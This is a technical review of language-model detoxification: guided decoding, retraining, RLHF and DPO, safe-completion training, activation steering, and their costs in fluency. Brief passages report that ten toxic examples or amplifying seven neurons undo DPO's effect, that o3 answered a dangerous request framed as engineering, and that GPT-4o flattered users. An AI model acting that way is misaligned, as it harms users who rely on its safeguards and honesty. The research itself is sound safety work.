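The imitation is a hidden Markov model. It treats a text as a series of hidden states, each of which determines the probabilities of the next word and the next state. Suppose there are two states, "calm" and "heated". At each word, a calm text stays calm 90% of the time, and a heated text stays heated 80% of the time. Calm words are never abusive, and heated ones are abusive 10% of the time. The chance that the next word is clean is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 from the calm state and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 from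 the heated one. The software uses these two numbers to compute the chance that the next two words are both clean, then the next three, and so on, which accounts for every possible continuation without listing any. After twenty steps, the chance that the next twenty words are all clean is 59% from the calm state and 47% from the heated one.

The real model has thousands of states, but is still much worse than a language model at using context. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues changed "they fired the coach" to "they fired the employee", an ordinary hidden Markov model made almost the same predictions about what would follow. Their method, LTLA, therefore uses the language model's activations to estimate the current hidden state, and uses the hidden Markov model only to calculate what comes next. Much of that calculation doesn't depend on the prompt, so LTLA can do it in advance. LTLA slows generation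 by only 14%.

LTLA reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 25.4% to 1.5%. An ordinary hidden Markov model had already reduced it to 1.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from calculating ahead, and little from the better use of context. The paper compares these results with 12.8% for DExperts, but that figure dates from 2021, when the unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 52.0%. Perspective's scores have changed since then, so the comparison is unfair to DExperts. Relative to their own starting points, DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by about 75% and LTLA by about 94%.

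To keep the sum exact, Yidou-Weng and colleagues use a very simple toxicity classifier, which gives each token its own weight and combines the weights. LTLA can therefore detect when an insulting word is likely to come up in the next few tokens. But it can't detect an insult made entirely of harmless words, such as the sentence about the people who should never be allowed near children, and the scores do not show this limitation.

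Another approach is to decide what a passage will mean before choosing any of its words. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, built a model that pauses after the prompt and forms a plan, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the whole continuation. The plan starts as random noise, and the model refines it in about 50 steps. At each step a small classifier can push the plan towards the attribute, following Bayes' theorem in the form

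direction of change = direction towards a plausible plan + s × direction towards the attribute

where s plays the same role as the exponent ω. The model then writes the text token by token, guided by the plan.

Lovelace and colleagues checked that the plan carries meaning. For a story about a carnival, a plan based on winning a pet at a game raised the probability of words like "ring toss" and "gold fish" more than that of ordinary connecting words. On 1,000 harmless prompts, their model wrote less toxic text than DExperts at the same level of fluency. But it was trained on newer and more heavily filtered web text than GPT-2, so some of the advantage may come from the training data rather than the planning. Developers can't simply add this kind of planning to an existing model, because the model has to learn to use plans.

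Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, need neither a special model nor a trained guide. Their method, TIDE, leaves the token probabilities alone and changes the embeddings of the prompt, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The software adds small random changes to the embeddings, has the model write a short text from each version, and scores the results for toxicity. From the differences it estimates which change would lower the score, using the formula

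g = average of [(score with change U − original score) ÷ μ] × U

Here U is a random change and μ (mu) is its size. The software moves the embeddings a small step opposite to g and repeats the process until the text scores below 0.5. The changes are so small that the altered embeddings still correspond to the same words.

In a test on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, TIDE reduced the share for which GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic text in three attempts from 63.9% to 0.3%. RAD at its strongest setting reduced it to 4.6%, and DExperts only to 56.2%. These figures overstate TIDE's advantage, because Perspective graded the results and also guided TIDE's search, which stopped only when the text passed or the attempts ran out. The other methods had no access to Perspective. RAD had a slightly better average worst score, which doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold (0.134, compared with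 0.156 for TIDE), but its text was less fluent. When the researchers graded the texts with Detoxify instead, TIDE kept its advantage at similar fluency.

Like best-of-k selection, TIDE evaluates finished texts, so it has to generate text repeatedly. On the largest model in the study, each step required 17 texts. Even when these were generated in parallel, the search took up to about nine seconds, compared with about one second for RAD. The texts were only 20 tokens long, so a full chat reply would take longer.

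### Which models researchers have steered

Most of the evidence comes from small models, and much of it from GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Method | Models in the tests described here |
|---|---|
| PPLM and FUDGE | GPT-2, 345 million parameters |
| GeDi | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| DExperts | GPT-2, 774 million; GPT-3 Ada |
| RAD and TIDE | GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, from 774 million to 8 billion |
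| LTLA | GPT-2, 774 million; Qwen2-VL, 2 billion |
| Planning before writing | a model based on GPT-2, 956 million |

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested the largest models, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its method resembles DExperts without the expert. It creates the anti-expert by training only 100 artificial tokens, which are placed before the prompt to bring out toxic text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method reduced toxicity at all three sizes.

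Their results also cast doubt on using small guides to steer large models, which is one of the attractions of DExperts. Steering worked best when the toxic guide was built on the same model it steered. Of all the pairings of Llama 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter guide with a 70-billion-parameter main model left the most toxicity. Steering may therefore take more computation as the main model grows.

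Nearly all these experiments used models that only continue a text. Saglam and Kalogerias chose models without safety training because these are more likely to write abuse. The main exception is Qwen2-VL, a small model trained to follow instructions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues had it describe images from a collection of hateful memes. Its average worst toxicity score fell from 0.249 to 0.188 with LTLA, and to 0.224 when they only asked it to avoid toxic language.

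The results may not carry over to current chat assistants, which are much more capable and have had extensive post-training. An assistant that rarely insults anyone benefits less from steering, and its most serious failures are more often politely worded harmful instructions than rude words. None of these studies reports that a company uses the methods in a chat service, but a company could do so without announcing it, and users could not easily tell from the replies.

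## Retraining the model and steering its activations

Changing word probabilities takes extra computation for every token. Retraining changes the weights, so the developer does it once and every copy of the retrained model includes the change. Activation steering, like the methods in the last section, leaves the weights unchanged, but it modifies the model's internal activations.

### Further training on clean text

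The simplest form of retraining continues pretraining on text without abuse. Training still lowers the average of

−log P(token | text before it)

but only over clean text. Nothing in this formula keeps the model close to the original. It stays close only if the extra training is short, or if the new text resembles what it would have written anyway.

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, used this second idea. They had a model write 100,000 documents, scored them with Perspective, kept the least toxic half and trained the model on those. In the best version, they prompted the model with the first halves of the cleanest documents it had already written. The table shows the toxicity probability of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on all the RealToxicityPrompts prompts.

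| Treatment | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Training on comments that people had labelled harmless | 61% |
| Training on the least toxic web text | 43% |
| Training on the model's own least toxic text | 37% |
| DExperts | 18% |
| Training on its own text, plus DExperts | 14% |

The harmless comments did not help. DExperts was much more effective than any of the training, but it also made the model's predictions worse (the next section covers this side effect and others like it). Perspective both selected the training text and graded the results, but human raters also preferred the model trained on its own text to the one trained on web text.

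The researchers also compared five models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Their toxicity probabilities were almost identical, from 57% to 59%, which suggests that toxicity comes from the data rather than the model's size. But the larger models were harder to detoxify. Training a model on text it had generated reduced toxic output by 37% in a model with about 8 billion parameters and by 27% in the largest.

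### Learning from rewards

Training on clean text shows a model what to write. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) points out that it does not contrast this with what to avoid. Quark, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds that contrast. The model writes many texts, a classifier scores them, and the software sorts them into bands from worst to best. The software then trains the model on all the texts, each with a marker for its band. When the model writes for a user, the software always supplies the marker for the best band. The markers work like the control codes in CTRL, except that the training text comes from the model itself and the cycle repeats as the model improves. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its original version.

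Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that has learned to predict which of two replies people prefer. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β (beta) sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The best possible solution has a simple form:

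new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

This is almost the rule that RAD applies to single tokens, but here training builds it into the weights.

Suppose a model answers a prompt politely 80% of the time and with an insult 20% of the time. The polite reply has a reward of 1, the insult has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of the polite reply by e², or about 7.4, so the insult's share falls to 3.3%. The average reward is then 0.967 and the KL divergence is about 0.125 nats, so the reward minus β times the divergence is 0.905. A model that never used the insult would have an average reward of 1, but its divergence of 0.223 nats would reduce the total to 0.888. The penalty that protects the model's other abilities therefore preserves a little of the behaviour the developer wants to remove. A smaller β leaves less of that behaviour but increases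 the risk that training will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, wrote 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3 on prompts that included an instruction to be respectful, according to Wang, Ping and colleagues. The figure doesn't measure the effect of the training on prompts without that instruction.

### From refusals to safe answers

Developers of chat assistants long used rewards mainly to teach a model when to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why OpenAI changed this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, a model trained to refuse, for technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. Refusal training had taught it to respond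 based on the user's apparent intent rather than the content of its answer.

The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the second, reinforcement learning uses the reward

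reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Dangerous instructions score 0 for safety and so earn nothing, however useful they are. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, and earn 0.1. A refusal that explains the risk and offers a safe alternative might earn 0.6, because the helpfulness score also covers indirect help.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies safer when a request could serve good or bad ends. On clearly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall, while helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that increase occurred because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score. But people who compared the two models' replies to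 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy, also found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old model's.

When the newer models gave unsafe replies, those replies were usually less harmful. GPT-5's reasoning model was trained with safe completions. On prompts about biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of its unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so this training may explain only part of the gap.

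The method did not improve everything. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster GPT-5 model handled requests for threatening hate speech significantly worse than GPT-4o, although it did better on illegal activities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure for such requests. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor in every safety category, while refusing fewer harmless requests and adding fewer judgemental caveats. OpenAI ran these tests without its outside filters, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

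Anthropic's recent models show a similar shift, with some of the old trade-offs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more likely than its predecessor to ask what something is for before making it. In computer-security tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's responses in conversations about reducing harm were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable, a natural risk of replacing refusals with answers.

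### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, without training a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is possible because of the KL penalty. Rearranging the solution given earlier shows what reward a trained model implies:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt. In the usual model of human choice, the probability that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels out. DPO adjusts the weights to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, by minimising

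−log σ(β × log(new ÷ original, preferred reply) − β × log(new ÷ original, rejected reply))

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in rewards into a probability.

At the start of training, the new and original models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose training then makes a harmless reply 1.2 times as likely as before and a toxic one a tenth as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference in reward is about 0.25, and the harmless reply's chance of being preferred rises to 56%. The formula includes the original model's probabilities to limit how far the new model moves from it. But the loss depends only on the difference in reward, so training can also lower it by making both replies less likely, as long as the toxic reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

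### What DPO changes inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how this training changes the model's weights. They trained the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuations, and PPLM, run in reverse, steered it to write the toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, DPO reduced the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.208. After training, GPT-2 continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of a swearword.

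Much of GPT-2's processing happens in units called neurons, each with two sets of weights. One set, the key, determines which internal states activate the neuron. The other, the value, is what the neuron adds to the state when activated, making some words more likely and others less. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose values promote insults and swearwords. DPO left these values, and almost every other weight in the model, practically unchanged. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less.

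To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues amplified the keys of just seven toxic neurons, making them easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity hardly changed. DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write abuse without removing it. They suspect the KL penalty is the reason, since it favours many small changes over a few large ones.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, corrected part of this account. In GPT-2 and three newer models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activation levels and left everything else unchanged. This produced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that quietening these neurons is not the main way DPO reduces toxicity.

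The rest came from small changes in neurons throughout the model. A little over half of these neurons shifted away from toxicity and the others shifted towards it, so the net reduction in toxicity was small. Some of the helpful changes strengthened neurons that make toxic words less likely, which the first study had not considered. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes that reduced toxicity, they got a larger effect than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and a slightly smaller one in the other two models. The weights had again barely changed, so the later study supports the claim that DPO leaves the toxic components in place, but it revises the explanation of how the model avoids using them.

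If the ability is still there, a little more training might bring it back. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tested this and proposed a stronger method called REPO. REPO trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless tokens by the model's activations, and trains the model to make their activations indistinguishable. A KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. The table shows average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts.

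| Model and method | Before treatment | After treatment | After further training on ten toxic examples | Under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 |

Ten examples undid almost half of DPO's improvement in GPT-2 and a quarter of it in Gemma. REPO was more durable but still lost some of its effect, so "erasure" is too strong a word for it. Both models are small, and REPO's advantage over DPO was much smaller in Gemma.

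### Steering the activations

The shift that DPO produces can also be added by hand. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows why the two are related. Just before a model chooses a token, its state is a list of numbers, h, and each token has its own list, e. For two candidate tokens A and B,

log P(A) − log P(B) = h · (e_A − e_B)

Training that favours A over B therefore tends to push h in the direction e_A − e_B, so *MetaSteer* describes DPO as approximately adding one nearly fixed direction to the model's state. The equation is exact for a single pair of tokens, but extending it to whole replies is only a local approximation. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' results suggest that this approximation works better for some models than others. When they removed the average direction of DPO's shift from the activations, about a third of the toxicity that DPO had removed returned in GPT-2, but almost none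 returned in Gemma.

Activation steering takes four steps:

1. Run contrasting texts through the model, such as toxic sentences and harmless paraphrases, and record the activations.
2. Subtract the average activation for the toxic texts from the average for the harmless ones. The result is the steering direction.
3. Choose where to intervene. This can be a whole layer or particular attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.
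4. While the model writes, add the direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at each token.

Suppose a head produces only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for toxic texts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction from the toxic average to the harmless one is (−2, 1). At a strength of 0.5, steering adds half of that direction, which changes an activation of (3, 2) to (2, 2.5).

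*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the third step. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, was designed to make answers more truthful, a use covered in a later section. It picks the heads with the most accurate probes, as Li and colleagues did. But a head can contain information about toxicity without causing toxic output. CausalDetox instead estimates the probability that a text would be toxic with a certain signal in the head and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the method calculates a lower bound from ordinary data, using a second network to account for influences that many heads share, such as the topic. The researchers don't claim that this fully identifies causes.

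They then add to each chosen head

strength × spread of the head's activations × direction

The next table shows results for toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs such sentences with harmless rewrites by people. Detoxify scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and a language model rated fluency from 0 to 2. The arrows compare unsteered text with text steered by CausalDetox.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, heads chosen by accuracy | Toxicity, CausalDetox | Perplexity | Fluency |
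|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 13.0 → 13.4 | 1.47 → 1.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 12.9 → 13.9 | 1.78 → 1.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 9.4 → 10.5 | 1.83 → 1.70 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 12.2 → 12.9 | 1.97 → 1.97 |

CausalDetox also had the lowest toxicity on two other sets of prompts, making it the best of the three options in all twelve comparisons. Most of its leads over the accuracy-based choice are small relative to the variation between runs, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. Two people also rated 60 of LLaMA's texts, and the average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.203 with the older method and to 0.184 with CausalDetox. This human evaluation adds little evidence, because the difference between the two methods amounts to about one text.

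Choosing the steering strength is difficult because a setting that works for one model can be useless or destructive in another. When the researchers steered 72 of LLaMA's heads at double the usual strength, toxicity fell to 0.01, but fluency fell to 0.45 and perplexity more than doubled. Toxicity classifiers give low scores to incoherent text as well as to harmless text. Mistral broke down in the same way at the usual strength once they steered 18 heads instead of 5. Qwen barely responded to stronger steering, and became slightly more toxic with 72 heads steered.

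A single direction also applies the same correction to every kind of abuse. A variant of CausalDetox finds the stored examples most similar to each prompt and computes a direction mainly from those. This reduced LLaMA's toxicity on one set of prompts from 0.183 to 0.173, but searching for the examples slows every reply. Fine-tuning the selected heads reduced toxicity on the same prompts from 0.250 to between 0.220 and 0.231, and steering the fine-tuned model reduced it to 0.169.

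### Steering only when needed

Steering every reply also changes the many that needed no correction. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether the model's activations already point towards refusing. It finds the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that the model answers. If the activations, averaged over all layers, point away from refusal, it leaves the reply alone. In the paper's tests, one older method for deciding when to steer intervened on many ordinary mathematics problems, and another missed many harmful prompts.

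AltSteer then aims for the kind of reply that safe-completion training teaches. It uses a second direction, from bare refusals towards refusals with a reason and a safe alternative, and removes any part that overlaps with the first. The strengths change as the reply grows:

refusal strength = starting value × (1 − √(i ÷ T))

alternative strength = starting value × (1 + √(i ÷ T))

Here i is the number of tokens so far and T is the maximum length. A quarter of the way through, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards an alternative has grown by half. Kwon and colleagues report that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, replied more constructively to harmful requests and were no less useful on harmless ones. But steering starts only if a harmful prompt activates the model's own tendency to refuse.

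### Training, steering or an instruction

Yang and colleagues compared steering and DPO on the same models and prompts. They set the strength of steering so that it would roughly preserve the quality of the text. These are Detoxify scores:

| Model | Untreated | Steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
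| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

DPO did better on every model, though only slightly on Gemma. It also had fewer side effects on Llama. A measure of how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones fell from 0.225 to 0.187 with steering, but only to 0.221 with DPO. Yang and colleagues then tried a finer kind of steering that nudges many neurons separately, depending on whether each one promotes or opposes toxicity. It matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models, but reduced the word overlap more than DPO did. (The training data matters too, since Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text were easier to steer.)

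Steering is much easier to reverse than training. A company can adjust steering for each request or switch it off immediately, whereas undoing training means going back to a saved copy of the old weights or training again. But steering is weak protection for a model with public weights, because anyone can run the model without it. Removing the effects of DPO takes some work, though ten examples can be enough to undo much of that training.

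A developer can also tell the model to avoid abuse. The tests of CausalDetox compare it only with no steering and with another kind of steering, so they don't show whether a sentence in the prompt would have worked as well. Written instructions do help current assistants. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt, the text the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 responded less well than earlier models to some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt.

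OpenAI considers system prompts easy to change but less powerful than post-training. In 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too eager to flatter users, the company withdrew the update and rewrote the earlier version's system prompt. For GPT-5, it scored replies for flattery and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In OpenAI's tests, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model.

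## What control costs in fluency, ability and coverage

Making a model less toxic leaves it fewer texts to choose from, but those texts need not be worse. Researchers often expect the writing to get worse, and Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, expect even an effective method to raise perplexity slightly because the model has fewer options. A short calculation shows how little control has to worsen the writing.

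### The least that control can cost

Suppose a model writes each text x with probability P(x), and a share q of what it writes is toxic. A developer wants a new distribution Q that never produces a toxic text but otherwise stays as close to P as possible. The KL divergence between them is

KL(Q ‖ P) = the sum over all texts of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) ÷ P(x))

The closest such Q is the one that Bayes' theorem gives. It removes the toxic texts and divides the probability of every other text by 1 − q, so that the total is one again. The ratio Q(x) ÷ P(x) is then 1 ÷ (1 − q) for every text that Q can produce, and the sum reduces to

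KL(Q ‖ P) = −ln(1 − q)

No other toxicity-free distribution is closer. For any such distribution R,

KL(R ‖ P) = −ln(1 − q) + KL(R ‖ Q)

and the last term is never negative.

To avoid all toxic text, a model must diverge from the original by at least 0.01 nats if 1% of the original's texts are toxic, 0.22 nats if 20% are, and 2.30 nats if 90% are. Control therefore changes the model little after an ordinary prompt and much more after one that nearly always leads to abuse. If a prompt breaks off in the middle of an insult, the few harmless ways to finish it may well be awkward.

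The model necessarily loses variety. A model that chose evenly among 1,000 texts, 200 of them toxic, would now choose among the other 800. The harmless texts keep their relative probabilities, so average fluency falls only if the toxic texts were more fluent than the rest.

Even then, the loss is small when toxic text is rare. Removing a share q of the texts can multiply average perplexity by at most 1 ÷ (1 − q), because perplexity is never negative. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability of 52% corresponds to a rate of about 3% per text. Perfect control would therefore have raised its average perplexity from 25.5 to at most 26.2, though the limit is somewhat higher if a few prompts produced most of the toxic text. DExperts raised average perplexity to 32.4 and GeDi raised it to 60.0, so most of the increase was avoidable.

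### Where the extra cost comes from

The avoidable part is KL(R ‖ Q), which can come from a poor estimate of the attribute. If a classifier rules out the 20% of texts that are toxic but also another 30% that are harmless, the KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.22 to −ln(0.5), or 0.69 nats.

Deciding one token at a time also changes a model's output more than necessary. In an earlier example, a model continued "People from that town should never be" with "allowed" 70% of the time and "underestimated" 30% of the time. Of the resulting sentences, 60% of those with "allowed" and 2% of those with "underestimated" were abusive. Removing the abusive sentences shifts the output distribution from the original by a KL divergence of at least 0.56 nats. Software that leaves the first choice alone and removes the abuse only afterwards produces too many sentences containing "allowed", which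 raises the divergence to 0.65 nats.

Control that is too strong can move the model much further from its original distribution. For example, a model might be equally likely to write two texts whose chances of being harmless are 0.9 and 0.6. With the exponent ω at 1, as Bayes' theorem requires, control produces a divergence of 0.02 nats from the original distribution and raises the average chance of a harmless text from 0.75 to 0.78. With ω at 10, the average chance rises to 0.89, but the divergence is about 30 times as large because the model almost never writes the second text.

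Experiments show that the trade-off depends on the method. When Weng and colleagues raised the strength of their method from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell but perplexity rose. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, tested MuCoLa, which repeatedly revises a whole passage to bring a classifier's toxicity estimate below a threshold. Once the passage meets the threshold, only the original model's probabilities guide further revision. On 100 prompts, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced toxicity and left perplexity largely unchanged. In a separate test on controlling mood, a stricter threshold reduced variety, the kind of loss the calculation predicts. MuCoLa also takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation.

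### A table with four sources

Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare eleven methods on GPT-2 Large, extending a table from the same group's 2025 paper (Weng and colleagues). The earlier paper's appendix shows that most rows were copied from other papers, with four from Liu and colleagues, two from Kumar and colleagues, and two from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). The group ran DPO and its own methods itself, and apparently the untreated model too.

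In the table below, diversity is the number of different two-token sequences in a model's continuations, divided by the length of those continuations. The perplexities come from GPT-2 XL, a larger model. The last column gives the untreated model's scores from the same paper as the rest of the row.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Diversity | Perplexity | Origin of the row | Untreated model there (toxicity probability; perplexity) |
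|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 0.87 | 25.57 | own run | – |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 0.84 | 31.21 | Liu and colleagues | 52.0%; 25.45 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 0.86 | 32.58 | Liu and colleagues | 52.0%; 25.45 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 0.84 | 60.03 | Liu and colleagues | 52.0%; 25.45 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 0.84 | 32.41 | Liu and colleagues | 52.0%; 25.45 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 0.78 | 12.97 | Kumar and colleagues | 52.0%; 25.45 |
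| MuCoLa | 8.8% | 0.82 | 29.92 | Kumar and colleagues | 52.0%; 25.45 |
| PPO (a form of reinforcement learning) | 4.4% | 0.80 | 14.27 | Lu and colleagues | 52.0%; 11.31 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.80 | 12.47 | Lu and colleagues | 52.0%; 11.31 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 0.76 | 21.59 | own run | 25.4%; 25.57 |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 1.6% | 0.85 | 29.83 | own run | 25.4%; 25.57 |
| LTLA | 1.5% | 0.85 | 29.81 | own run | 25.4%; 25.57 |

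Changes to Perspective's scoring are probably why PPLM and further training on clean text seem to make the model more toxic when the last column is ignored. Further training reduced the toxicity probability by about 31% compared with its own starting point. No single factor can convert the old scores into new ones, because the update affected some methods more than others. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts from the older experiments, further training on clean text improved relative to the other methods.

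The published table also seems to contain a copying error. It gives FUDGE an expected maximum toxicity of 0.302, but Kumar and colleagues reported 0.437. In their table, 0.302 is the figure for DExperts.

Weng and colleagues cross out the perplexities of FUDGE, PPO, Quark and DPO, which are all below that of the untreated model, and suggest that such low values often mean repetitive text. A simpler explanation for PPO and Quark is that Lu and colleagues probably calculated perplexity differently. Their table gives the untreated model a perplexity of 11.31, less than half the figure in the other papers. Compared with that figure, Quark raised perplexity by 10% and PPO by 26%. Their test on controlling mood has the same discrepancy, as they report 11.42 for a model that Liu and colleagues had put at 29.28.

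Lu and colleagues also copied the results for DExperts and GeDi from the older paper, so their table makes Quark's advantage in fluency look larger than it is. Their human raters saw a much smaller advantage, finding Quark's text more fluent than that of DExperts in 26% of comparisons and less fluent in 21%.

FUDGE and DPO each lowered perplexity below its own starting point, but both lost variety. DPO's diversity fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different continuations, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. Only about 1% of the untreated model's continuations were toxic, too few for their removal to explain such a large fall.

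### What a low perplexity can hide

Repetitive text has a low perplexity because it is predictable. If a model writes "very very very very" and the judging model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the perplexity is 2.2, far lower than that of any method in the table. Kumar and colleagues therefore rank methods by how close their perplexity is to the untreated model's, not by how low it is. Longer passages from their own method often ended in repetition. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which repeated the DExperts experiment with GPT-2, also had to choose its settings to counter repetition.

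A low diversity score doesn't prove that the prose is bad. Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency and diversity of sets of 25 continuations by Gemma 2B from 1 to 5. DPO raised the fluency rating from 3.76 to 3.94 and lowered diversity from 2.93 to 2.86. Each continuation may have read well even though the continuations in a set were more alike.

High perplexity can also be misleading. DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, but people judged its text as fluent as GPT-2's. One reason may be that a few very strange texts can greatly raise the average. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report an average perplexity of 39.6 and a maximum of 1,570 for one method in a test where models had to use given keywords.

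The length of the text also matters. When the same researchers had GPT-2 Large write continuations of 1,000 tokens, the untreated model's perplexity was 13.74, about half its value on short texts. LTLA reduced the expected maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 with no loss of fluency as measured by perplexity, which was 13.65. Diversity fell only slightly, from 0.787 to 0.774.

### Losing the meaning

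The continuations in these tests have no original meaning to preserve, so the tests can't show whether control changes what a text says. Rewriting a toxic sentence is a better test, because the rewritten sentence should make the same point without the abuse.

*Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared detoxification systems on 671 sentences from ParaDetox. One classifier checked whether each rewrite was toxic, and another checked whether it was grammatical. A third model measured how similar the rewrite was in meaning to the original by representing the meaning of each as a list of numbers and comparing the lists. All scores are out of 100.

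| Rewriter | Non-toxic | Similar in meaning | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 |
| YOPO | 82.3 | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given five examples | 66.3 | 58.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by Yu and colleagues | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |

Every system in the main comparison scored at least 87 for grammar, so fluency hardly distinguishes good rewriters from bad ones. Scores for similarity in meaning to the original text ranged from about 59 to 89. DetoxLLM had the best grammar score but nearly the worst score for meaning. It learned from ChatGPT's rewrites, which tend to replace the whole sentence. A faithful rewrite may score lower on grammar partly because it keeps an angry comment's careless grammar.

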